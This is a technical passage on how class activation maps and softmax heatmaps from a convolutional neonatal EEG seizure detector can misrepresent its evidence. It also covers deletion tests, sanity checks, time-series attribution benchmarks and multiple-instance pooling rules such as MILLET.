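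In each of windows A, B and C, the evidence differences in the four cells add up to 3, so their mean is 0.75 and the detector gives each window a seizure probability of 0.68. Their heatmaps, however, have little in common. In A, the first cell adds 1.5 to the score difference and the other three subtract 0.25 each. In B, every cell adds a little under 0.2. In C, the first cell adds 5 and the other three subtract a total of 4.25.

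The detector chose seizure for window C because the first cell's evidence difference of 20 outweighs the total of 17 towards background in the other three. But the heatmap shows one warm cell and three that are as cold as the scale allows, so a reader could reasonably guess that the detector chose background. Large evidence differences look almost the same on the colour scale. The first cells of A and C have evidence differences of 6 and 20, but their heatmap values are 0.998 and 1.000. On a screen with 256 colour levels, every evidence difference above about 6.2 gets the top colour.

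Window D has the opposite problem. Three of its four cells show 0.73, but together they add only 0.75 to the score difference, and the last cell subtracts 1.5, so the detector's seizure probability is 0.32. A nurse who saw this map and heard no alarm would have reason to distrust either the alarm or the map.

Classifying a window by the mean of its heatmap, with a threshold of 0.5, would give the wrong class for A, C and D. The mean equals *P* when all cells are equal, as in B, and is close to *P* when all the evidence differences are small. Between −1 and 1 the sigmoid is nearly a straight line, so the colours are nearly proportional to the contributions. Outside that range the sigmoid flattens, so the same change in evidence changes the colour less. An increase in *d*ᵢ from 0 to 1 raises the heatmap value by 0.23, but an increase from 3.5 to 4.5 raises it by less than 0.02. A confident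 detection needs a mean evidence difference of around 3.5, so the distortion is worst in the windows that set off alarms.

The subtraction also hides whether both filters responded strongly or neither did. A cell with values (0, 0) and a cell with values (9, 9) both have an evidence difference of 0 and a heatmap value of 0.5. This is correct for the current score, which neither cell changes, but the underlying EEG may be very different. In the first cell neither filter responded, which is quite likely with a ReLU because it turns every negative result into zero. In the second, both responded strongly, and removing an artefact that was driving the background response would raise the evidence difference from 0 to 9. Plotting the two final maps separately would distinguish these cases, which no map of *d*ᵢ or *h*ᵢ can do.

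Windows A, B and C give the same probability, so they incur the same loss against the same label. Training on them therefore does not favour any of these patterns over the others, whether the evidence is concentrated in one place or spread evenly.

### Rescaling each map to its own range

Most published CAMs use a different conversion to colour. Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest value in the map from every cell and divides by the range, so the lowest cell becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A related rule, max scaling, only divides by the highest value, and negative cells then usually drop to zero. A third possibility is a softmax over time,

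*a*ᵢ = exp(*d*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*d*ⱼ),

which makes the cells compete with each other for a total of 1. In the softmax heatmap the two classes compete within a cell, so the formulas look alike but answer different questions. Applied to the evidence differences of the four windows, the rules give:

| Window | *P* | Min-max scaling | Softmax over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.68 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 |
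| B | 0.68 | undefined (zero divided by zero) | 0.25 four times |
| C | 0.68 | 1, 0, 0, 0.04 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 |
| D | 0.32 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0.00 |

Min-max scaling gives three cells of window D the strongest colour, although the detector classified the window as background. It sets the highest value in any map with unequal values to 1, even if the evidence behind that value is negligible. This works for someone who already knows the classification and wants to find the most relevant part of the window. It is a poor choice for a monitor that shows hours of mostly normal EEG, because every quiet window would contain a bright patch.

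The softmax over time has the same limitation. Adding a constant to every *d*ᵢ leaves it unchanged, so evidence differences of 6, −1, −1, −1 and of 0, −7, −7, −7 produce identical maps, although the detector gives the first window a probability of 0.68 and the second 0.005. The softmax values also depend on the length of the recording. In an even map, each cell gets 0.019 if there are 53 cells, but 0.002 if there are 469, as in a one-minute recording. Some networks calculate such weights over time and use them to reach their prediction, and *Sea-Net* counts the lack of this normalisation as a limitation of its baseline's attention weights. Applying the softmax to the Cork maps afterwards changes only how they are displayed.

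Scaling can distort the middle of a map as well as its ends. For example, min-max scaling turns evidence differences of 3, 0, 0 and 0 into 1, 0, 0 and 0. If the last value drops to −27, the two neutral cells rise to 0.9, even though their evidence hasn't changed. In *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021) found that this happened in image classifiers often enough to damage results. An unusually low value in one place raised the rest of the map, and the software then marked almost the entire image as the object.

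They changed only the scaling rule and measured how well boxes drawn from the maps matched boxes drawn by people. For ordinary CAMs on a set of bird photographs, averaged over three network types, min-max scaling scored 61.1, max scaling 62.4, and their own rule, which subtracts a low percentile instead of the minimum, 64.3. A rule that replaces the highest value with the 90th percentile scored 60.2. On a different dataset with a pixel-by-pixel measure, plain max scaling did best, so no rule was best in every test. The differences are modest, and agreement with human boxes measures only plausibility, but scaling alone changed the scores by a few points.

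The original CAM results also depended on a scaling rule. To locate an object, Zhou and colleagues kept the region above 20% of the map's maximum and drew a box around its largest connected part. Because the cut-off is relative to each image's maximum, the rule produces a region even when the evidence is weak. On the ImageNet test set, their best network was wrong in 42.9% of images with five guesses per image, or 37.1% with extra rules for choosing boxes. An older network trained on human-drawn boxes was wrong in 34.2%.

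### What is wrong with a scaled class map

Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021) raised a more basic objection in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution*. They analysed classifiers with the same last steps as the Cork detector: one map per class, an average over positions, and a softmax. They argued that the scaled map has no clear meaning because the scaling is not part of the network's calculation. The best description they could find for a CAM value was "hardly communicable even to experts in image recognition systems".

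They then checked the CAM against three requirements from the attribution literature. The first is that two models with identical outputs should get identical maps. Adding the same constant to every class map doesn't change the softmax output, but it does change a CAM with max scaling. Min-max scaling fixes this. The second requirement is that a location should get zero if and only if changing it would have no effect on the output. Max scaling gives zero to every negative cell, and min-max scaling gives zero to the lowest cell, but the model may be sensitive to any of these cells. The third is that the map's values should add up to the model's output, but those of a scaled CAM don't.

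The softmax heatmap does a little better, because a constant added to both maps cancels within each cell and leaves the colours unchanged. It still fails the first requirement in general, as the displaced filters showed, and so does the unscaled *d*ᵢ. The heatmap fails the second requirement if 0.5 stands for "no effect", because a cell with values (9, 9) gets 0.5 even though changing its EEG would change the score. It also fails the third, because the heatmap values of window A have a sum of 1.80 and a mean of 0.45, and neither is the probability. The evidence differences meet the third requirement if the output being explained is the score difference.

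Kim and colleagues addressed the problem by changing the model. Their network gives each location a probability of holding the decisive cue and applies a softmax across the classes there. It then multiplies the two and adds up the products over all locations, so the values in the map sum to the predicted probability by construction. This change lowered classification accuracy somewhat. The Cork design, by contrast, applies a softmax at each cell only when the map is drawn.

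The rule for converting CAM values to colours also affects how people compare models. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues drew CAMs for two networks on infrared spectra of chicken, pork and turkey, with red for high contribution and blue for almost none. The maps from the fully convolutional network, which was 83% accurate, had broad areas of cyan, green and yellow. Those from a residual network, which was 97% accurate, had more dark red and dark blue. They interpreted the stronger contrast as greater confidence in filtering out irrelevant regions, and suggested that this probably explained the difference in accuracy. They give the weighted sum but no rule for converting it to colour. If they scaled each map from its own minimum to its own maximum, a single extreme value could push the rest of the curve towards the middle colours, and the contrast would not be evidence of confidence. Without the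 rule, the meaning of blue is also uncertain, because the lowest value in a CAM may be strong evidence against the class.

The Cork detector could use a simpler display. Software could colour each cell by *d*ᵢ/*n*, with a neutral shade at zero, one colour for positive values, another for negative values, and the same range for every recording. Each colour would then represent the cell's exact contribution to the log-odds, and the contributions would sum to the log-odds. Because the values are unbounded, the colour range needs a limit, and values beyond it would saturate, as they do now. But an engineer could choose that limit after looking at the values a trained detector produces, whereas the sigmoid's saturation points are fixed.

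### The minute from 2017

In their 2017 figure, O'Shea and colleagues plotted the two final feature maps as separate curves in raw units, without a softmax heatmap. The curves appear below a minute of EEG from a baby whose data was not used in training.

Raw curves are useful here because they don't saturate and they distinguish (0, 0) from (9, 9). But the team chose the ten highlighted seconds from the seizure curve alone, which is a weakness. In a segment that the network classified as seizure with a probability of 0.97, the background values were presumably low for most of the minute, so selecting by *d*ᵢ might well have picked the same ten seconds. In a borderline segment, the two selections could differ.

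The probability is harder to interpret than the curves. The network classifies eight seconds at a time, and O'Shea and colleagues say they had not yet used its ability to accept longer inputs. They don't explain how they got a single probability for the whole minute. They may have averaged the window probabilities, or averaged all the cells first and then computed a probability. These methods can give very different results for identical maps. Suppose the mean evidence difference is 8 in the first half of a recording and −1 in the second. Averaging the cells gives 3.5 and a probability of 0.97, while averaging the two probabilities, 0.9997 and 0.27, gives 0.63.

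### The 25 seconds from 2020

The coloured trace in the 2020 paper shows a seizure visible in only one channel, the one between the right frontal and right central electrodes. A good map should therefore be warm in that channel and cool in the other two. O'Shea and colleagues offer the trace as an illustration and report no measure of how well the colours match the seizure in time or by channel.

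In the caption, the colours are described as "the probability of seizure". In the main text, the same values are the level of "seizure-ness" and mark patterns that contributed highly to the decision. Probability and contribution are different, since the 0.998 in the first cell of window A doesn't show whether that cell contributed 1.5 or 5. The value is also doubtful as a probability. If it were well calibrated, about 73% of the cells showing 0.73 would lie in seizures. Training doesn't ensure this, because it compares labels with the output for a whole window, not with individual cells.

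The paper omits several details that would affect the heatmap. It describes two detectors, one that handles a single channel at a time and one that takes all channels together, but doesn't specify which produced the heatmap. It also doesn't give a rule for filling the gaps between cells or explain how a detector that works on eight-second windows produced a heatmap covering 25 seconds.

Joining windows would be straightforward for the 2017 network because the cells of overlapping windows coincide. In the 2020 design, as O'Shea identifies it, cells are 27 samples apart, so the cells of one window fall between those of the next and only line up again after 27 windows. To get a 25-second map, one could run the network once over all 25 seconds, or run it on 18 overlapping windows with at most five cells each and then interleave or average the results. These procedures give different numbers of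 values at different times, and averaging would also smooth the map.

Later work by the Cork group used a simpler signal, a network's seizure probability, to direct attention. *A method for AI assisted human interpretation of neonatal EEG* (Gomez-Quintana, O'Shea and colleagues, 2022) converts EEG into sound and uses the probability, updated every second, to play probable seizures slowly and the rest quickly. In one example, an hour of EEG with two seizures plays in three seconds. The probability of a window is less precise in time than a cell, but it is the number that training compares with the labels.

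### The maximum across channels

The detector that takes all channels together adds one more step between the cells and the decision. It averages over time within each channel and then keeps the highest result. If *D*₁, *D*₂ and so on are the mean evidence differences of the channels, the simplest version of this is

*P* = σ(max(*D*₁, *D*₂, …)).

The exact sum over cells now holds only for the channel with the highest mean evidence difference. Suppose three channels have means of 3, 2.5 and −2. The probability is σ(3) = 0.95. The second channel would look almost as warm as the first, because it would give 0.92 on its own, but it contributes nothing to the probability. If its mean fell from 2.5 to −10, the whole channel would turn cold, but the probability would stay at 0.95. The second channel doesn't affect the first one's value either, because each channel passes through the same filters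 separately.

Removing the first channel also has little effect, because the second is enough to keep the probability at 0.92. An engineer who deletes one channel at a time might conclude that neither matters, even though either is enough to raise the alarm. Colouring both channels is a sensible way to show where the EEG resembles a seizure, but it doesn't correctly show what produced this decision.

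O'Shea and colleagues write that the layer takes the maximum across the feature maps from all channels, which could also mean that it takes separate maxima for the seizure and background maps. The two class scores might then come from different channels. If one channel had scores of 4 for seizure and 0 for background, and another had 0 and 5, the maxima would be 4 and 5. Their difference of −1 would give a seizure probability of 0.27, whereas the first channel alone would give 0.98. A per-cell softmax takes both values from the same channel, so in this case it would combine pairs of values that were not used together in the decision.

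Under the simpler version, the display is easy to correct. The software already identifies the channel with the maximum in each window, so it could mark that channel and leave the others coloured but less prominent. The mark would sometimes jump between channels from one second to the next, either because the seizure had moved or because two channels were nearly tied. Comparing the channel means would distinguish the two cases.

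## Testing whether a heatmap reflects the model

In the Cork detector, each cell adds a known amount to the score difference, but a clinician takes the colours over the EEG to mark the samples that mattered. Only an experiment can show whether those samples did matter. A researcher can delete the highlighted samples and rerun the network, train a network on artificial data whose relevant time steps are known, or scramble the network's weights and see whether the map changes. In published benchmarks, maps of this family mostly do better than chance but miss much of the relevant data, and their scores depend heavily on how the test is designed.

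### Deletion tests

In a deletion test, the researcher ranks the time steps of a recording by their value on the heatmap, replaces the top few with something neutral such as zeros, runs the trained network again and notes the class score. The researcher then replaces the next few as well, and continues down the ranking. If the map is faithful, the score should fall steeply at the start. The score will eventually fall with any map, because enough deletion destroys the signal, so the researcher also deletes time steps in random order for comparison.

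AOPCR, the "area over the perturbation curve to random", condenses this into one number. Suppose a series has four segments and a class score of 4. Deleting the segments in the map's order brings the score to 1, 0, 0 and 0. The falls from the original score are 3, 4, 4 and 4, with a mean of 3.75. Deleting them in random order gives scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 on average over many tries, so the mean fall is 2.5. The AOPCR is the difference, 3.75 − 2.5 = 1.25. A map no better than chance gets 0, and a worse one gets a negative value. AOPCR is in units of the class score, so a network whose scores grow with longer training can get a higher value from the same ranking.

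A steep fall is evidence that the output depends more on the deleted samples than on samples picked at random. It doesn't show that those samples contain a seizure, or that the colours are proportional to the contributions. AOPCR uses only the order of the values, which the sigmoid doesn't change. The softmax heatmap and the evidence difference *d*ᵢ therefore rank the cells identically and get the same AOPCR, so AOPCR can't detect the heatmap's saturation at high values.

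### Data with known relevant time steps

In the synthetic approach, the researcher generates thousands of series, plants a pattern at a random position in each, and makes the class depend on that pattern. After training, the model's heatmap should be highest where the pattern is.

NDCG@n (normalised discounted cumulative gain) scores the *n* highest-ranked time steps. A relevant step in place *r* adds 1/log₂(*r* + 1), which is 1 in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.50 in third. The total is then divided by that of a perfect ranking, which is 2.13 if three steps are relevant and *n* is 3. A map with relevant steps in first and third place totals 1.50, so its NDCG@3 is 1.50/2.13 = 0.70. With relevant steps in second and third place, the score is 0.53.

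Several benchmarks use the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) instead. Precision is the share of highlighted steps that are relevant, and the AUPRC averages precision as more steps are highlighted, until all the relevant ones are included. A perfect map scores 1 and a random one scores roughly the share of relevant steps in the series, so an AUPRC of 0.4 is poor if 40% of the steps are relevant but good if 5% are.

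These tests score a heatmap against where information was planted in the data, but the network may rely on only part of that information, or on something else. Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, object to an earlier benchmark for assuming that the model uses all of the planted information and nothing else. For example, a network from Early and colleagues produced a map for a planted cutoff that was high mainly at the start and end of the affected stretch. A network may need only those two edges to recognise a cutoff, but the map scores lower on NDCG@n because it leaves out the middle.

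### Randomising the weights

Julius Adebayo and colleagues introduced a different kind of check, for image classifiers, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, either cumulatively across layers or one layer at a time, and drew the map again. If the map hardly changes, it cannot be showing what the network learned. They also trained networks on data with shuffled labels, which removes any real relationship between the inputs and the labels.

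According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the tested methods fully passed. For a handwritten zero, most methods gave very similar maps whether the network was trained on true or random labels. Maps that looked the same sometimes differed numerically, so whether a method passes can depend on how one measures similarity.

Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Get Me Wrong*, adapted the check to time series and included a fully convolutional network among their models. They randomised the layers one after another, from output to input, and after each step compared the new map with the original using the structural similarity index. The check is one of six measures in their framework. These measures were nearly uncorrelated, and no explanation method was consistently best on all six. They cited later work showing that the check's outcome depends on the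 data, and advised against relying on it alone.

Failing a sanity check is strong evidence against a map, but passing is only weak evidence for it. The Cork heatmap should pass the first step almost automatically, because the final maps are the output of the last layer and new weights there will change them. It is more useful to compare where the trained and scrambled maps are bright. Large waves produce large values in almost any filter, so a scrambled network may also respond most strongly to high-voltage bursts, with the sign of *d*ᵢ left to chance. If the magnitude of *d*ᵢ peaked in the same places before and after scrambling, the highlights would reflect voltage more than anything the detector had learned about seizures.

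### Grad-CAM and when it equals CAM

Most benchmarks test Grad-CAM instead of CAM, because it works on networks without average pooling. It gets its weights from gradients. Let *A*ₖ(*t*) be the value of feature map *k* at time *t*, and *y* the class score. The weight of map *k* is the average over time of the derivative of *y* with respect to *A*ₖ(*t*),

*α*ₖ = (1/*n*) Σₜ ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ(*t*),

and the Grad-CAM value at time *t* is max(0, Σₖ *α*ₖ *A*ₖ(*t*)).

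If the network averages its last feature maps over time and then applies a linear classifier with weights *w*ₖ, every derivative of *y* with respect to map *k* equals *w*ₖ/*n*, and so does *α*ₖ. Grad-CAM is then the CAM divided by *n*, with negative values set to zero. For the Cork detector, with the two final maps as the feature maps and the score difference as *y*, Grad-CAM gives max(0, *d*ᵢ/*n*), the positive part of the exact contribution.

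CAM and Grad-CAM differ when a dense layer follows the feature maps. The derivative then varies across time steps, and Grad-CAM averages out that variation. A Grad-CAM score from such a network is therefore only indirect evidence about CAM.

### Benchmarks on time series

In their opening example, Turbé and colleagues applied four explanation methods to the same network and the same ECG, and got four markedly different maps. The disagreement alone doesn't show which maps are wrong, since the methods define relevance differently. But a cardiologist who sees only one map can't know that another method would have highlighted other beats.

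To compare explanation methods, Turbé and colleagues ran deletion tests on a synthetic dataset, an ECG dataset and FordA, a standard dataset for diagnosing machine faults. They deleted the time steps ranked most relevant and those ranked least relevant, because removing the least relevant steps should barely affect the output. They tested a convolutional network, a recurrent network and a transformer. All six explanation methods were variants of SHAP or of gradient-based attribution, so the study illustrates the disagreement between methods but doesn't evaluate CAM.

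Grad-CAM did well in an earlier benchmark. In *Explainable Deep Learning for Medical Time Series Data*, Frick, Glüge and colleagues (2021) inserted square waves into artificial time series and trained a convolutional network to perfect accuracy. On three datasets, Grad-CAM and its refinement Grad-CAM++ put a larger share of their total value inside the relevant region than the five other methods did, and missed less of that region. The methods performed far worse on another dataset, in which the signal dropped to zero in the relevant region.

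Frick and colleagues attribute the collapse to the multiplication in Grad-CAM's formula. If the input is zero, the feature maps are zero, and so is the heatmap. This holds only when the layers add no constants, but the Cork layers add them. The finding still matters for EEG, where a nearly flat stretch can be informative. Frick and colleagues' network used max pooling and a dense output layer, so its Grad-CAM was not a CAM.

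Results were less favorable in a newer paper, *TimeSliver* (Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026), which tested twelve methods against its own model. In that model, each segment of the input adds a traceable amount to an internal summary. The table gives the AUPRC for some of these methods on four synthetic datasets. Integrated Gradients, included for comparison, adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

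| Dataset | What determines the class | Random | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients | TimeSliver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreqSum | Sum of the frequencies of two planted waves | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| SeqComb-UV | Two rising or falling stretches, one channel | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.97 |
| SeqComb-MV | The same, four channels | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.94 |
| LowVar | An unusually quiet stretch in one channel | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.99 |

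Grad-CAM scores far above chance in every row, but also far from perfect. The convolutional network it explained classified three of the datasets without error and the fourth with 93% accuracy, so the maps were imprecise even though the network had clearly detected the patterns. TimeSliver's scores come from a different network as well as a different method, so its lead can't be attributed to the method alone. Some of the gap may arise because the convolutional network used only part of each planted pattern. Pandey and colleagues don't specify how that network pools over time, so it is unclear whether its Grad-CAM was equivalent to CAM.

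They also used real single-channel EEG sleep recordings from 20 healthy people, with five sleep stages as the classes. They kept only the highest-ranked time steps, set the rest to zero, retrained networks on the result and measured accuracy. Averaged over all settings that kept up to 20% of the recording, accuracy was 47% for random selection, 54% for Grad-CAM, 71% for Integrated Gradients and 73% for TimeSliver. Grad-CAM was therefore 17 percentage points below Integrated Gradients, although it had outperformed Integrated Gradients on three of the four synthetic datasets.

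Retraining avoids testing a network on damaged recordings unlike those it was trained on. However, Turbé and colleagues point out that the retrained network is a new model and may not use the same features as the original. High accuracy then shows that the kept samples contain information about sleep stage, but not that the original network relied on them. The pattern of gaps may also reveal the class, because the method that chose the gaps started from the original network's prediction.

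Xie, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorMoE*, used a model that, like the Cork detector, computes each class score as an exact sum of contributions from patches of the input, though they did not test CAM or Grad-CAM. They made four synthetic datasets by planting short patterns in noise. Two also contain striking distractors unrelated to the class. The other two contain a weak shift along a whole channel that varies with the class but is not marked in the answer key.

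On the datasets with the shift, plain gradients scored below random, with AUPRCs of 0.15 against 0.20 and 0.32 against 0.39. The model's own exact contributions reached 0.58 and 0.64 on these datasets, and 0.80 and 0.75 on the datasets with distractors. An exact sum therefore doesn't guarantee a close match with the planted pattern. The scoring may partly explain the mismatch, because it counts only the planted pattern as correct. If a network used the shift, its evidence would be spread across the entire series, and a heatmap that showed this faithfully would score lower.

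There is little direct evidence on networks with average pooling. In the most relevant study, Early and colleagues tested CAM on three such networks and found that it performed well above random on synthetic web-traffic data.

### Why the tests themselves mislead

Replacing samples creates recordings unlike any in the network's training data. Setting a second of EEG to zero makes the trace jump to a flat line and back, and the detector's short filters will respond to the jumps. Replacing scattered samples is worse because each gap adds two more jumps. The class score may then fall because the recording no longer resembles the training data, even if the replaced samples carried no evidence.

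Turbé and colleagues dealt with this by corrupting random parts of the recordings during training, so that the network had already been trained on similar gaps before the test. This is sensible for a benchmark but less useful for a detector already in service, because the test is then run on a retrained network rather than the one used on the ward.

The choice of replacement for deleted time steps can reverse a test's result. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, generated series of 150 time steps with one shape planted in noise. The two classes had the same shape but differed in its height or length. They scored each map by deleting time steps in two orders, most relevant first and least relevant first, and averaging the class probability for each order. The score is the least-relevant-first average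 minus the most-relevant-first average, so a good map gets a positive score, up to 1.

In one case the shape was a rising trend, weak in one class and strong in the other, and the team applied Integrated Gradients to a convolutional network called InceptionTime. When they replaced samples with random noise, the maps scored 0.18 for the weak class and 0.33 for the strong one. When they used zeros instead, the same maps scored −0.01 and 0.72, which makes them look useless for the weak class and excellent for the strong one.

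In six of the eight datasets, deletion scores were higher for the class with the weaker or shorter shape. In seven, scores against the known locations were better for the other class. Within each dataset and class, the two kinds of score were barely correlated, with coefficients from −0.18 to 0.29. Baer and colleagues conclude that deletion tests measure what the network is sensitive to, which may not be where the distinguishing shape lies. The result is relevant here because their networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, normally end in average pooling, but they tested gradients, Integrated Gradients and occlusion, not CAM.

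For a seizure detector, a flat line probably looks more like background than like a seizure, so setting parts of the signal to zero would lower the seizure score almost regardless of which parts were chosen, but could hardly lower the background score. Averaging the two classes together would hide this difference.

The value used to replace deleted input can change the result of a deletion test. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, applied deletion tests to a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. They measured the area under the model's confidence curve as they removed patches, so lower scores are better. When they painted the patches black, Grad-CAM scored 0.347, Gradient Attention Rollout 0.346 and random deletion 0.355. When they used each image's minimum intensity instead, Grad-CAM scored 0.323, Gradient Attention Rollout 0.327 and random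 deletion 0.476.

The change in first place means little, because those gaps are much smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. The collapse under black patches is more serious, because the extreme values disturbed the model so much that a good map and a random one did about equally well. Poolpol and colleagues prefer to block the patches inside the transformer's attention calculation, which removes them without painting over the image. This method can't be used on convolutional networks, because they have no attention calculation.

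### A test for the neonatal heatmap

The 2017 and 2020 papers by O'Shea and colleagues report neither a deletion test nor a sanity check. The 2017 network would be easier to test because its cells are narrow.

A test of the heatmap has to change the EEG samples and run the network again. Because the network averages its cells, an engineer could instead remove a stretch of EEG by leaving out every cell that overlaps it and averaging the others. This would avoid feeding the network an artificial signal, but the result would follow entirely from the values of *d*ᵢ. Leaving out the highest values always lowers the mean, so the map would pass the test whatever the EEG contained.

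The best replacement is probably background EEG from the same baby and channel, taken from outside the marked seizures and blended in over a few samples at each end. The network has seen plenty of such signal. The steps could be:

1. Take a minute of seizure from a baby whose data the network did not train on, calculate the 469 values of *d*ᵢ, and place each at the centre of its receptive field.
2. Replace the 47 samples under the highest cell, rerun the network, and record the change in the score difference (the probability barely moves near 1).
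3. Do the same with blocks at random positions, and with the block that has the highest voltage.
4. Repeat with several background clips, and once with zeros to see how far the answer depends on the replacement.

This test works better on a minute than on an eight-second window, because a minute has room for 40 separate blocks. Replacing a block changes 23 or 24 cells, which is 5% of the cells in the minute but almost half of those in a window.

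The comparison with voltage matters because anyone can find the largest waves without a neural network. If replacing them lowered the score as much as replacing the highlighted block, the clinician would learn nothing extra from the map. It would also help to move the replaced block a few cells to either side, since the detector's output doesn't fix the map's exact position in time. If a shifted block consistently produced a larger fall in the score, the colours would be in the wrong place.

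False alarms should be tested separately. If replacing the warmest block in a seizure-free minute stopped the alarm, the heatmap would have correctly marked what triggered it. The results should then be averaged within each baby before comparing across the 18, because thousands of windows from one baby are not independent tests.

For the 2020 detector, a block would have to be between 133 and 256 samples long to cover the input that a single cell depends on. A minute holds only 7 to 14 such blocks, so even a clearly successful test would confirm the position of a highlight only to within several seconds.

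## Training networks to score each time step

A label on a whole window constrains only the pooled score, so many maps can fit the label equally well. Researchers have tried to improve the maps by changing how the network combines its time steps into that score. For plain fully convolutional networks like the Cork detector, the gains so far are small.

### What a window label tells each cell

Take a window with label *y*, which is 1 for seizure and 0 for background. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is

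*L* = −*y* ln *P* − (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *P*),

where *P* is the sigmoid of the mean evidence difference. The derivative of the loss with respect to any one cell is

∂*L*/∂*d*ᵢ = (*P* − *y*)/*n*.

The right-hand side doesn't depend on *i*. If the detector gives a seizure window a probability of 0.68, training pushes each of its 53 cells towards seizure by the same amount, 0.32/53, whether the EEG under the cell shows a clear rhythm or a pause.

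The network can't freely shift evidence between cells, because the same filters produce every cell in every window. If a filter responded to ordinary background in seizure windows, it would also respond to it in background windows, where training would reduce the response. Over thousands of windows, training tends to leave high values on patterns that are more common in seizures, which is why maps learned from window labels are often informative.

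It doesn't turn the values into probabilities, though. Suppose a window has five stretches of EEG, each justifying log-odds of 0.7 on its own, or a probability of 0.67 if seizure and background were equally likely beforehand. If the stretches are independent evidence, their log-odds add up to 3.5, a probability of 0.97. The detector takes a mean instead of a sum, so it can output 3.5 only if the cells' evidence differences average 3.5. The softmax heatmap then shows about 0.97 in each stretch, although the EEG there justifies only 0.67. When the evidence is concentrated in fewer cells, their values must be even larger. If a quarter of the cells carry the pattern and the rest have an evidence difference of −1, the pattern cells need 17 to bring the mean to 3.5. A detector with accurate window probabilities is therefore likely to have overconfident cells.

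### Bags, instances and pooling rules

Multiple instance learning handles labels of this kind. Each label applies to a collection of instances, called a bag, and the model scores every instance even though the instances have no labels of their own. In the original version, a bag is positive if and only if at least one instance is positive. This rule suits EEG channels, since a seizure in one channel is enough, and the 2020 detector applies it by taking the maximum across channels. The rule suits time less well, because no single second of EEG can meet a definition of seizure that requires ten seconds.

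Early and colleagues dropped this assumption when they applied multiple instance learning to general time-series classification. In their framework, MILLET, each series is a bag and each time step is an instance, and the model must make a prediction for every step in order to make one for the series. They used it with three standard networks that normally use global average pooling: the fully convolutional network (FCN) of Wang and colleagues, ResNet and InceptionTime.

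The table compares the ways of computing a class score from time steps. Here *z*ᵢ is the list of feature-map values at time step *i*, *c* is the classifier for one class, and *a*ᵢ is an attention weight between 0 and 1, which a small extra network calculates from *z*ᵢ.

| Pooling rule | Class score | Map |
|---|---|---|
| Average the features, then classify | *c*((1/*n*) Σ *z*ᵢ) | CAM, calculated afterwards |
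| Instance: classify each step, then average | (1/*n*) Σ *c*(*z*ᵢ) | *c*(*z*ᵢ) |
| Attention | *c*((1/*n*) Σ *a*ᵢ*z*ᵢ) | *a*ᵢ |
| Additive | (1/*n*) Σ *c*(*a*ᵢ*z*ᵢ) | *a*ᵢ*c*(*a*ᵢ*z*ᵢ) |
| Conjunctive | (1/*n*) Σ *a*ᵢ*c*(*z*ᵢ) | *a*ᵢ*c*(*z*ᵢ) |

Conjunctive pooling, introduced with MILLET, gives a time step a high score only if both the attention network and the classifier give it a high value. Early and colleagues expected this to work better than additive pooling because the classifier receives the features before attention changes them.

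The rules are more similar than they look in the table. MILLET's classifier is a single linear layer, so instance pooling gives the same class score as average pooling, and its map is the CAM plus a constant. Attention and additive pooling also give the same class score as each other and differ only in their maps. An attention map shows only *a*ᵢ, which is the same for every class and can't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it.

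The Cork detector already uses instance pooling, since it averages its two final maps. Making it conjunctive would require a third map for the attention weights, and each cell would then contribute *a*ᵢ*d*ᵢ/*n* to the score difference. The heatmap would also have to change, because a softmax heatmap of *d*ᵢ ignores the attention weights. A cell with an evidence difference of 6 and an attention weight of 0.05 would still show 0.998, but it would contribute only as much as an unweighted cell with an evidence difference of 0.3.

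### MILLET on data with known relevant steps

To test the maps, Early and colleagues generated a dataset called WebTraffic, which imitates a week of visits to a website. Each series has 1,008 time steps, one every ten minutes, with a daily and a weekly rhythm. One of the ten classes is unaltered. In eight others, the generator changes a random stretch lasting six hours to two days, for example by reversing it in time, smoothing it, adding a peak or cutting it to almost zero. The last class has spikes at scattered single steps. The generator records which steps it altered. The dataset has 500 series for training and 500 for testing.

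Five copies were trained for each combination of network and pooling rule, and their outputs were averaged. The table gives AOPCR, the deletion-test score, followed by NDCG@n, which measures agreement with the known steps.

| Network | CAM with average pooling | MILLET, instance pooling | MILLET, best result on each measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 12.780 / 0.532 | 12.841 / 0.540 | 14.522 / 0.540 |
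| ResNet | 20.995 / 0.582 | 23.090 / 0.584 | 24.880 / 0.591 |
| InceptionTime | 12.470 / 0.707 | 13.192 / 0.704 | 13.192 / 0.704 |

All of these maps are far better than chance and SHAP. A random ranking would get an NDCG@n of about 0.15 on these data, and SHAP reached at best 1.977 and 0.283 on the FCN. In a separate speed test, SHAP took over 800 times as long as MILLET.

On the FCN, however, MILLET barely improves on CAM. Additive pooling gave the AOPCR of 14.522, but its NDCG@n was 0.532, the same as CAM's. Instance pooling gave the NDCG@n of 0.540, only 0.008 higher than CAM's, with almost the same AOPCR as CAM. The algebra predicts this similarity, because the two models differ only in padding, dropout, and the fixed positional encoding that MILLET adds to the features.

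The position code is an odd addition to instance pooling because, with a linear classifier, it can't help distinguish one series from another. It adds the same curve to every series' map, and so the same constant to every series' average score. The curve can still change which time steps the map highlights.

On InceptionTime, CAM's NDCG@n was only 0.003 higher than MILLET's. Early and colleagues attribute this to MILLET's sparser maps, but a difference this small hardly needs an explanation.

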